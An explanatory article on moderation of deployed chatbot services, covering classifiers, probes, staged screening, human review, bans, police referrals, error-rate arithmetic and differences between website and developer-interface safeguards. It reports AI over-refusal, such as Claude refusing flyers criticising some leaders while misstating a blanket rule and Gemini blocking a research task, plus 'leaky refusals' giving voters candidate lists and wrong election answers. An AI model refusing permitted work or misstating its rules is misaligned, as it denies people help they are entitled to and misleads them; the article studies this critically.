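# Human oversight and content moderation of deployed language model services

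## What moderating a language model service involves

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models that their makers have trained further to hold conversations and refuse some requests. A provider is a company that runs such a model and offers it to the public or to other businesses. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, Anthropic of Claude, Google of Gemini and xAI of Grok.

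Each provider publishes a usage policy, which sets out what people may do with the service. Moderation involves setting rules for what goes into and comes out of the service, detecting breaches and acting on them. Software does most of this moderation because each provider handles far more conversations than its staff could read. Human oversight requires people with the information, time and authority to check what the software does and change it, so someone who confirms the software's decisions every few seconds doesn't really provide oversight.

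### The path of a message

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how a character could smuggle a rifle into a concert hall. The model's first response depends on its training. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to still discuss violence for factual, historical or educational reasons without operational detail. So the novelist should get help with the scene but not a working method. Refusing to help with the scene at all, when the rules allow it, would be over-refusal.

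Meanwhile, other programs check the exchange. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as threats of violence, and a score above some threshold triggers an action. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves versions of Claude (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). Several can run at once during a conversation, each looking for one type of harm. When one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, for example, the system can steer the reply by adding instructions to the standing text that Claude receives along with the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. Anthropic may also temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break the rules. In *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company concedes that these filters produce both false positives, where they flag harmless content, and false negatives,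 where they miss harmful content. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers for images and audio as well, and both companies compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material.

A flag is an automatic mark that a conversation or account may break the rules. Flags are separate from refusals, so the novelist could get a good answer and still be flagged, or be refused without being flagged.

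It is a little unclear what happens after a conversation is flagged. In its account of how it handles violence, dated 28 April 2026, OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, including the surrounding exchange and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer review or find a violation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, which covers all kinds of violations and was updated six days later, says only that the team "may review flagged content". The most likely reading is that staff review flags for violence and leave many other flags unreviewed. A reviewer who can see the forty pages of the novelist's manuscript above the question will probably dismiss the flag, but one who sees only the question may not.

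If the reviewer finds a breach, the provider can warn the user, restrict the account or close it. For the most serious breaches, OpenAI also closes the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. In October 2026 it announced a milder measure. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). A banned user can appeal by email and add information. OpenAI commits to reversing the decision if the appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may" give reasons.

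The numbers are large. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. It is hard to believe that a person read a conversation before each of those bans. (Many may not have called for it, since Anthropic also closes accounts for breaking its rules on which countries it serves.)

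In rare cases the provider reports a user to the police on its own initiative. This is called a referral, and it differs from handing over data when a court or agency demands it. OpenAI refers a case when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it doesn't require the user to have specified a target, a means and a time. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin. Reports of child sexual abuse material are much more common. OpenAI made 126,597 in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic made 15,079, of which 12,614 came from matching image fingerprints.

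Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Such protections depend on knowing which users are teenagers. OpenAI relies partly on age prediction, which automatically estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use their account.

### How this differs from social media

Most public debate about moderation developed around social media, which is only partly comparable to a language model service. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) quotes the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's definition of social media platforms, which host and circulate what users share "without having produced or commissioned the bulk of the content". A chatbot provider's own model produces the responses. If it writes out a plan of attack, the provider has supplied that plan, whereas a social media company that overlooks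 a threatening post has failed to remove something a user wrote.

That responsibility comes with more control, because the provider can act before the text exists, while social media moderators act on posts that users have already written. Gahntz (2023) pointed out early on, in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, that companies can build moderation into the model, add it as a filter or impose it through restrictions on use. The same control makes it easy to block too much. Gahntz gives the example of the image generator Midjourney, which for a time blocked any prompt containing the word "cervix".

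Moderation also raises a privacy problem, because a provider that wants to catch more harm has to look harder at conversations that people believed were private. On social media, other users can see a post and report it, but a conversation with a chatbot usually has only one human party, and a person planning something terrible won't report himself. OpenAI does take reports from users and outsiders, and parts of its service are public, such as its forums and the store where people share customised versions of ChatGPT. But in an ordinary private chat, most likely nobody will notice a problem unless the provider's own software does.

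Harm can also build up over weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that a message may seem harmless on its own while the pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. Gizmodo reported OpenAI's admission that its model's safety performance can also degrade in longer interactions, which may be the ones that most need a careful model.

Social media also has slow harms, such as harassment campaigns and radicalisation, so the difference is one of degree, but its moderation developed around the single post. Blackwell describes commercial moderators who review hundreds of items a day and decide each in seconds. Nobody can assess three weeks of conversation in seconds. Anthropic partly addresses this problem for harmful cyber use and for models that operate a computer. Its software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose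 an influence operation whose separate steps all look innocent.

### Provider, business and user

Many people use these models through another company's product, such as a shop's help window or a homework app, without visiting a chatbot's own site. That company accesses the model through the provider's developer interface, usually called an API, which makes it a third party between the provider and the user.

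The provider trains the model, writes the usage policy, and can cut off a business that breaks it. The business decides what its product is for, sets narrower rules if it wants them, and adds its own checks, as Snapchat did after launching its My AI chatbot. Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls safety "a shared responsibility" and the company's business partners "a second line of defense". OpenAI publishes teen safety policies that developers can adapt. It urges developers to add monitoring and user controls as well, and notes that the published policies are less extensive than its own. Users are responsible for what they ask the model to do. They can complain about its responses, but may not know which company to complain to.

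This division leaves gaps. Anthropic describes its matching of images against known abuse material as a check on its own products. It also advises businesses to store an identifier with every call to the model and to consider assigning one to each user, but lets them decide whether to pass those identifiers on. Without them, a provider sees messages from one corporate customer and can't easily tell which came from the same person. Only the business could then notice a pattern that took weeks to form, and only if it was monitoring for one.

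### Five kinds of gap

If a man spends a month telling a chatbot about a former colleague he hates, moderation could fail at several points. The usage policy may not cover his messages, because it forbids threats and he never makes one. If a rule does cover them, the system may not detect them, because each message scores below the threshold. If they are flagged, the review may be inadequate, because the reviewer has one minute and sees only the last exchange. A sound decision may still have no effect, because he opens a new account the evening the company bans him, or because nobody makes the referral a reviewer recommended. And if there is no outside check, nobody beyond the company can find out whether his case was rare or one of thousands.

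The same gaps that let dangerous people go undetected can also harm the novelist. She may be banned because no rule protects fiction, nobody looks for false positives, and the reviewer approves the ban without scrutiny. Even if her appeal succeeds, her account may stay closed, and no outsider may count cases like hers.

Of the five gaps, the lack of an outside check is the hardest for a provider to close alone. According to Constantin, OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report on violence prevention for early 2027. The report may well be informative, but it won't be an outside check, because OpenAI will be reporting on itself.

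### Trust and legitimacy

Failures like these can damage both trust and legitimacy, which people often confuse. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a service or company they cannot check. Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to make and enforce its rules, which a person can hold even when they dislike a particular decision.

Trusting a language model service is different from accepting its moderation as legitimate. A nurse who asks ChatGPT about drug interactions every day and acts on the answers trusts the service, but she may also think that OpenAI has no right to decide which of her conversations a stranger reads. She would still appear in usage figures as a satisfied customer. Her neighbour, who lost his account over a joke that a reviewer misread, accepts that a company may ban people but wouldn't now rely on this one for anything.

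*Managing Legitimacy* (1995), by the sociologist Mark Suchman, gives the best-known account of legitimacy in the study of organisations. It defines legitimacy as a generalised perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within some socially constructed system of norms and beliefs. Because the perception is generalised, it can survive a single scandal, though a history of them will wear it down. Legitimacy is pragmatic when people support an organisation because it serves their interests. It is moral when they judge that the organisation does the right thing, based on its results, procedures, structure or leaders. Cognitive legitimacy involves hardly any judgement, because the organisation simply makes sense to people or they take it so much for granted that they can't picture an alternative. Chatbot providers presumably have plenty of pragmatic legitimacy,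 given how many people use them. But probably few people take it for granted that a software company should read private conversations and decide whom to report, so providers need moral legitimacy for that part of their work.

The psychologist Tom Tyler's work suggests how an authority might earn legitimacy. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to say that they kept the law, and legitimacy mattered more than fear of punishment. Among people who had dealt with the police or a court, views of legitimacy depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. Tyler calls this fairness in how decisions are made procedural justice. In later work he says it involves a chance to tell one's side,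 neutral application of the rules, respectful treatment and reason to believe that the authority means well. An appeal that accepts new information gives users a chance to be heard, while a ban without reasons leaves them unable to judge whether the service applied its rules neutrally. The Chicago evidence has limits. It rests on what people said about their own conduct, and a Chicagoan can't switch to another police force as a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude. Researchers have since run experiments on fair procedure online.

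### Why accuracy is not enough

In *Content Moderation by LLM*, the legal scholar Tao Huang (2024) applies this way of thinking to online moderation. Huang criticizes research that judges moderation by the share of decisions it gets right. To measure that share, researchers need a standard of what is right, and they use the verdicts of human reviewers, who disagree. An American might read "William is such a Cheesehead" as a fond remark about a football fan, while a Dutch reader might see a wartime slur. Even careful experts with plenty of time sometimes disagree. Of 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the twenty years to June 2024, 26 had dissenting opinions.

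Huang's second point is that even when everyone agrees on what counts as an error, an accuracy score can't settle which kind of error is worse or show who is affected. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags. Raising one usually lowers the other, so whoever sets the threshold is choosing between more missed harm and more silenced speech. Huang also argues that a system that is right 99.99% of the time would still be troubling if the remaining errors fell mostly on one minority.

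Huang concludes from this that moderators should treat easy and hard cases differently. Most cases are easy, and moderators should decide those accurately and quickly and be open about how the system works. A case becomes hard when the facts or context are unclear, when the rule is vague, when two rules conflict, or when following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose. When Facebook removed the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, for example, its ban on child nudity conflicted with the value of showing people what war does. Huang says reasonable people won't agree on the answer in hard cases, so moderators can make a decision acceptable by justifying it well and giving users a real part in the process.

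A company could abuse this by calling any embarrassing mistake a hard case and offering a well-written explanation instead of a correct decision. Huang gives conditions for what makes a case hard but admits to having no clear line between hard cases and others, so this abuse remains possible.

Huang is writing about language models as moderators of social media, and only part of the argument applies to moderating the models themselves. Moderators still have to choose between kinds of error and consider who bears them. Huang's warning that language models were too slow and costly to take over the easy bulk of the work is out of date, since Anthropic already uses Claude-based classifiers that have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models handle text). Public participation is harder to carry over, because anyone could look at the napalm photograph and join the argument,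 but the public can't see a private conversation unless the user or the provider releases it.

Some of the hardest decisions about chatbots involve a difficulty that Huang's examples don't. When a reviewer asks whether a user is about to hurt someone, there is a right answer, and people who share the same values can still guess wrong. Accuracy matters enormously here, but nobody can measure it at the time, and people will disagree about how much evidence should be enough to call the police.

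Huang's main point holds up well when applied to one of OpenAI's newest rules. From late 2026, ChatGPT is to give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking" (OpenAI, quoted by Constantin). The model will no longer have to guess whether a user is a historian or an admirer of the killer, so it can apply the rule very accurately. The historian will get less help than before, but because the rule requires this, no measure of false positives or over-refusal will count it as a mistake.

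## Automatic screening of prompts and replies

Most rules are harder for software to apply than OpenAI's new rule about past mass attacks. For example, under a ban on threats, "I'm going to kill my brother" could be a real threat, a complaint about a borrowed car or a line from a play. Providers can automate decisions under such a rule in several ways, and they usually use more than one at a time.

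### From a written rule to a decision

The chatbot's own model does some of the screening, because the provider has trained it to refuse what the rules forbid. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a newer form of this training, called deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the safety policies directly and reasons about them when it answers. The model produces only a reply, without a score or a flag, so a refusal alone gives staff nothing to follow up.

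Models trained to refuse harmful requests look nearly perfect in simple tests but less so in realistic ones. Anyone can download OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b and run it without other screening. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the model passed a standard test on non-violent wrongdoing almost without error. In a second test, which used multi-turn conversations closer to what real users write, a grading model judged only 69% of the replies about non-violent wrongdoing to be safe, compared with 95% of the replies to people who expressed an intent to harm themselves. OpenAI designed the second test to be hard, so the model presumably does better on everyday traffic.

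Classifiers run alongside the model. To build a traditional one, staff collect thousands of texts and label each as safe or unsafe under the policy. The classifier learns what the unsafe texts have in common and then scores new ones. As OpenAI points out, it is not trained on the policy itself. If the examples included few insults between friends, its scores for such insults will be unreliable, even if the policy covers them clearly. Changing the policy also means retraining the classifier. But these classifiers are fast and cheap to run. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, looks for attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Its smallest version checks 512 tokens in about 19 milliseconds, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models.

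A classifier can score the prompt, the reply or both. Checking the prompt lets the provider act before the model writes anything, but the provider can't yet know what the model would write. Checking the reply alone can be inconclusive because its meaning may depend on the question. For example, "Mix the two in equal amounts and leave overnight" could finish a bread recipe or instructions for making something dangerous. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's current classifier, which first checks the prompt, then scores the reply together with the prompt every few words as the model writes, so it can stop a reply partway through.

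A reasoning model instead takes the written policy as an input along with the text, and produces a verdict and an explanation of its reasoning. OpenAI uses one internally, called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI has also released similar models, gpt-oss-safeguard, for other companies to use. Staff can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI says it often launches a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. A user could therefore get a refusal in the first week and an answer to the same question a month later.

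The written reasoning isn't a reliable record, even though a provider could show it to a banned user. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. Reasoning models are also slow and expensive, and OpenAI has found that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a reasoning model that works directly from the policy.

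Hash matching compares uploaded images with fingerprints of known child abuse material and returns either a match or no match. The software doesn't have to interpret the image, but it misses every image whose fingerprint isn't already on the list, including new ones. About a sixth of Anthropic's reports of such material in the first half of 2026 came from something other than a match.

Blocklists are a cruder method, in which software compares the text with a list of forbidden words or phrases and acts when it finds one. The software misses the same idea expressed in other words, and it can't tell a medical question from an obscene one, which is how Midjourney came to block "cervix". OpenAI uses blocklists to detect violence, along with classifiers, reasoning models and hash matching, but its account of these tools includes no error rates.

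### Precision, recall and rare harms

Error rates can sound much better than they are when the harm is rare. Precision and recall, written as formulas, help to show why:

- precision = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)
- recall = true flags ÷ (true flags + missed cases)

A classifier with low error rates can still produce mostly false flags when real threats are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 contain a real threat, and its classifier catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It finds 950 threats, but it also flags about 100,000 of the other 99,999,000 conversations. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 950 ÷ 100,950, or just under 1%. Staff must either read all the flagged conversations or leave most of them unread.

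If engineers improved the classifier so that it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless conversations and still caught 95% of the threats, it would produce about 10,000 false flags, and its precision would rise to 950 ÷ 10,950, or about 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 100,000. Precision is low mostly because threats are rare. If one conversation in a hundred contained a threat, the original classifier would have a precision of about 91%.

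That improvement assumed a better classifier. A provider can also reduce false flags by raising the threshold on its current classifier, but it then catches fewer threats. The figures below, also invented, show what might happen.

| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 50 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 700 | 300 | 10,000 | 6.5% |
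| High | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 29% |

Raising the threshold from low to medium removes 90,000 false flags but misses 250 more threats, so it removes 360 false flags for each extra threat missed. Raising it from medium to high removes only 30 for each. Precision improves at each step, so a provider that looked only at precision would choose the high threshold and miss most of the threats.

The best threshold depends on what a flag triggers. 100,000 false flags may be tolerable if each only makes the chatbot's next reply more careful, but they would be disastrous if each closed an account. A provider can use the same classifier for both actions, with a low threshold for the mild one and a high threshold for the severe one.

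Recall is also hard to measure on live conversations. Staff can check flags and count the false ones, but to count missed threats they would have to search the conversations that weren't flagged. With the low threshold, 50 threats remain among nearly 100 million unflagged conversations, so a random sample of a million would contain about 0.5 threats on average. Providers therefore estimate recall from test cases, which may not resemble the threats they miss.

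### Screening in stages

Many providers now screen everything with a small classifier and use a larger one to check what it flags. In the invented example, the small classifier with the low threshold passes on about 101,000 conversations. If the larger classifier recognises 95% of the real threats among them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 900 true flags and 1,000 false ones, a precision of 47%, while processing only one conversation in a thousand. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, and both may well mistake the same joke for a threat.

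Screening in two stages can reduce costs, as Anthropic found with its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added about 23% to the cost of running the model, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use. In the two-stage version they tried next, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on roughly 10% of exchanges. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the total screening cost because it processed every exchange.

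A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. A probe is a very small classifier that scores those numbers, and it needs almost no extra computing because the model produces the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe as the first stage of their screening system and a probe combined with a separate classifier as the second. The system used about a fortieth as much computing as a single large classifier that read every exchange. When they ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. *Exstill* puts the computing the system needs at roughly 1% of that for Claude Opus 4.0.

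A rate of 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, and most of those are probably harmless, since few people ask a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon. This is a big improvement on 0.38%, but it would still mean 50,000 interruptions across 100 million exchanges, and these classifiers cover only one narrow group of harms. Much less is known about what they miss. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system, and none found one approach that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. That is good evidence about determined attackers, at least of the kind Anthropic recruited, but it doesn't measure what share of harmful exchanges the classifiers catch among real users.

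Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because people defending a network ask many of the same questions as people attacking it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a system with two thresholds. It allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the higher one as attacks, and sends the rest to a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

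Kramár and colleagues set a probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary, harmless requests. Huang argues that somebody has to choose between kinds of error, and here the weights in the formula are that choice. Another company could run the same probe with different weights and block far more programmers.

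Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that adjusting thresholds was not enough to fix this. If a probe averages its scores over a long document, one harmful passage hardly affects the result, so they designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring part instead. These did better. Conversations with many turns, where harm can build up slowly, remain a partly unsolved problem.

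OpenAI also screens in stages. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall pick out anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing on this kind of reasoning. It sometimes shows users the reply while the check is still running, so they may see a harmful reply before OpenAI intervenes.

OpenAI reports that when Safety Reasoner had to apply several policies to each text at once, it got every verdict right for 52.2% of the texts, compared with 46.3% for the best gpt-oss-safeguard model. This test is strict. Even a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 94% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all ten right for only 54% of texts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in the test, so outsiders can't work out how often Safety Reasoner gets a single policy wrong.

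The company also reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Safety Reasoner scored 82.8% and 81.3% on two public collections of labelled texts. Its score on live traffic is likely to be far lower, because harmful texts are much rarer there than in such collections. The invented example shows how far precision falls when harmful texts are rare.

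Staged screening can miss harmful texts because the expensive classifier never checks what the cheap one lets through. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that simple classifiers based on word frequencies sometimes confidently scored harmful texts as harmless when the texts were unlike the classifiers' training data. An uncertain score would have sent those texts to the second stage. On one set of texts more like the training data, a simple classifier came within one percentage point of a much larger model's F1 score, at about a fifth of the cost. A provider that tested only on familiar texts could easily conclude that its cheap first stage was good enough.

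### What a single message can't show

Context can change how alarming a message is. Many people ask what time an office closes on Fridays, so a classifier that scores only that message shouldn't flag it. The same question is alarming if the user has spent a month telling the chatbot about a former colleague he hates and is now asking about her office. Context can also show that a threatening message is harmless, as when a user writes "I'm going to destroy her on Saturday" about someone he plays tennis with.

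The provider can give its software the whole conversation, but this costs more and, as Google found, makes classification harder. It also doesn't help if the man starts a new chat for each question. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a partial solution called safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can take into account in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

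If the man's earlier chats had produced a summary, the model would receive his question about closing time with a note about his anger towards a former colleague. It might then decline to help him find her, or try to calm him down. OpenAI describes the summaries as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies, but doesn't say whether they also affect which conversations its staff review.

OpenAI tested its updates on conversations it designed to imitate high-risk situations. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

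These results are encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the rates before or after the change. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, a difference that would matter greatly to a suicidal person using the service. The small gain for harm to others within one conversation might mean that the update didn't help much, or that the model was already good at this.

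OpenAI also scored the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations. For example, if a summary recorded a fictional character's plans as the novelist's own, ChatGPT might become oddly guarded when she asked about train times. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without summaries, but most ordinary users would have no difference to notice. A more useful test would survey people whose summaries contain mistakes. OpenAI hasn't reported how many such people there are, or whether they can see and correct their summaries.

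### Different safeguards for the same model

All of this screening is part of a service, and the same model may be available through several. A provider's own website can have standing instructions, filters and summaries that a business doesn't get when it uses the developer interface. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tried to measure the difference in *Dual Standards* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of FOCI, a venue for research on internet freedom. In October 2025 they put 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, both on the companies' websites and through their developer interfaces. The topics were religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and a mixed group that included violence and drugs.

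Two of the researchers decided together which reply in each pair was more heavily moderated. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, made the same comparison. The table shows how often each judge picked each reply across the 100 pairs. In the remaining pairs, the judge found both replies equally moderated or neither moderated.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: developer interface stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: developer interface stricter |
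|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter. The direction is the same in every row, but the human judges found a net difference of only two questions in a hundred for each model, which could easily be chance. Claude Haiku found a very large difference for ChatGPT, but it agreed with the humans on only 14% of those pairs, so it may have been responding to something other than moderation. The researchers' classifier, which scored each reply separately, found the opposite for Gemini, counting 89% of the replies from the developer interface as moderated and 78% of those from the website.

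The two routes did produce different replies. ChatGPT's were about twice as long on the website, whereas Gemini's were about a third longer through the developer interface. But the study had no harmless questions for comparison. Without them, it's hard to say whether the website held back on sensitive topics or simply had a different style on every topic. (The researchers had wanted to use Gemini as a judge too, but it blocked every attempt to assess moderation, citing safety. That is a rather neat false positive.)

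Access routes became a public issue the day before the US midterm elections of November 2026, when *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The error rates it cited came from Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that had commissioned tests of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The group's report, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), explains that the testers used the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions as their questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained wrong or outdated information, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in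 four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

The classifiers described above would probably miss these errors. A polite paragraph with the wrong registration deadline doesn't resemble a threat or instructions for making a weapon, and a classifier can't detect a false date from its wording. Providers have to rely on other safeguards, such as sending people to an official source or adding election instructions to the model's input. These safeguards can differ from one route to another.

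According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report, Anthropic's spokesperson said in the company's defence that part of a nonprofit's research had used the developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers with and without the developer interface and found them comparable. Outsiders can't settle the matter from these statements, because the nonprofit made its comparison internally and Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been missing. Anthropic presumably could settle it, because it knows which safeguards run where.

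Providers had used the same defence before. In early 2024 the news organisation Proof News found that models gave wrong answers about voting when it tested them through their developer interfaces, and Meta and Google said that their consumer chatbots would do better. For *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Proof News reporters put six of the questions to the consumer versions. Meta AI and Gemini now avoided errors by sending people elsewhere for answers. Claude and ChatGPT improved on some questions, though Claude also gave a link to a nonexistent website for Nevada voters. Six questions is a small sample, but the results suggest that the companies were at least partly right at the time.

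Even if Anthropic is right about 2026, its explanation is not very reassuring. A voter who asks about a deadline through a news site's chatbot built on Claude needs the correct date as much as someone on Claude's own site. In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic said it wanted Claude to give accurate answers about when, where and how to vote. It apparently didn't build those safeguards only for its own site. However, its older list of election measures mentions changes to Claude's instructions on claude.ai and, for the developer interface, audits of how customers use it. An audit might eventually catch a careless business, but it won't correct a wrong date before a voter reads it.

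NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts four of them gave lists of candidates to some of the invented voters. The nonprofit's researchers call these "leaky refusals". Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded that Claude had framed its lists as answers to the voter's stated criteria, and that these requests made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. Anthropic had also recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to handle such requests better. A business that writes its own instructions for Claude would probably have to make the same correction itself.

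## Wrongful refusals and uneven treatment

Claude gave voters lists of candidates when Anthropic apparently wanted it to handle such requests more cautiously. The opposite mistake, refusing a request the chatbot should have answered, gets less attention. If a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, there may be a victim, a court case and a news story. But a person who can't get help with a legal request usually gives up or tries another chatbot, and the provider may never hear about it.

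Engineers can try to correct over-refusal with better training, but if the model is correctly applying a rule that is too strict, only the provider's management can change it. People also complain about unequal treatment, such as when a chatbot will mock one country's leader but not another's.

### Criticism of governments

The most detailed recent evidence on political refusals comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board consists of 20 experts who rule on Meta's moderation of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust whose trustees are separate from the company. The Board tested one of Meta's models alongside competitors' models and says Meta had no role in the research. Meta's model did rather badly, so there is little sign of favouritism.

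In March 2026 the Board put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The other two asked for an argument justifying violence against the authorities and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

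The Board compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It used four targets in each place, such as "the King" or a named president, and repeated every request five times, which produced 13,524 replies. A classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

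On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. For China, they refused 45% (Calvert 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). Refusal rates for other kinds of requests did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups and more than 90% of violent requests.

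The averages hide large differences between models. These are the rates that the Board gives in its text for critical material (it calls the first model Claude Sonnet 4):

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
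| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests about each, so a model can be even-handed and still refuse a lot of legitimate political speech. Google's two models differed completely, so a single company policy probably doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's refusals.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III every time it was asked, but never against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. It refused four of the five requests about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan. In one of those refusals, it wrote that it couldn't make such flyers about world leaders and incorrectly added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country."

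The Board says it can't determine the cause, but it suggests that models absorb biases from the text they learn from, that later training adds to these biases, and that companies make choices about legal and political risk. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who worked on the project, goes slightly further in *An Export We Don't Want*. He takes the results to imply that the models are "somehow reflecting" the speech restrictions of repressive countries.

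Taiwan doesn't fit that interpretation well. It has robust protection for free speech, so its laws can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps the model's training made it more likely to refuse requests that come close to a dispute with China.

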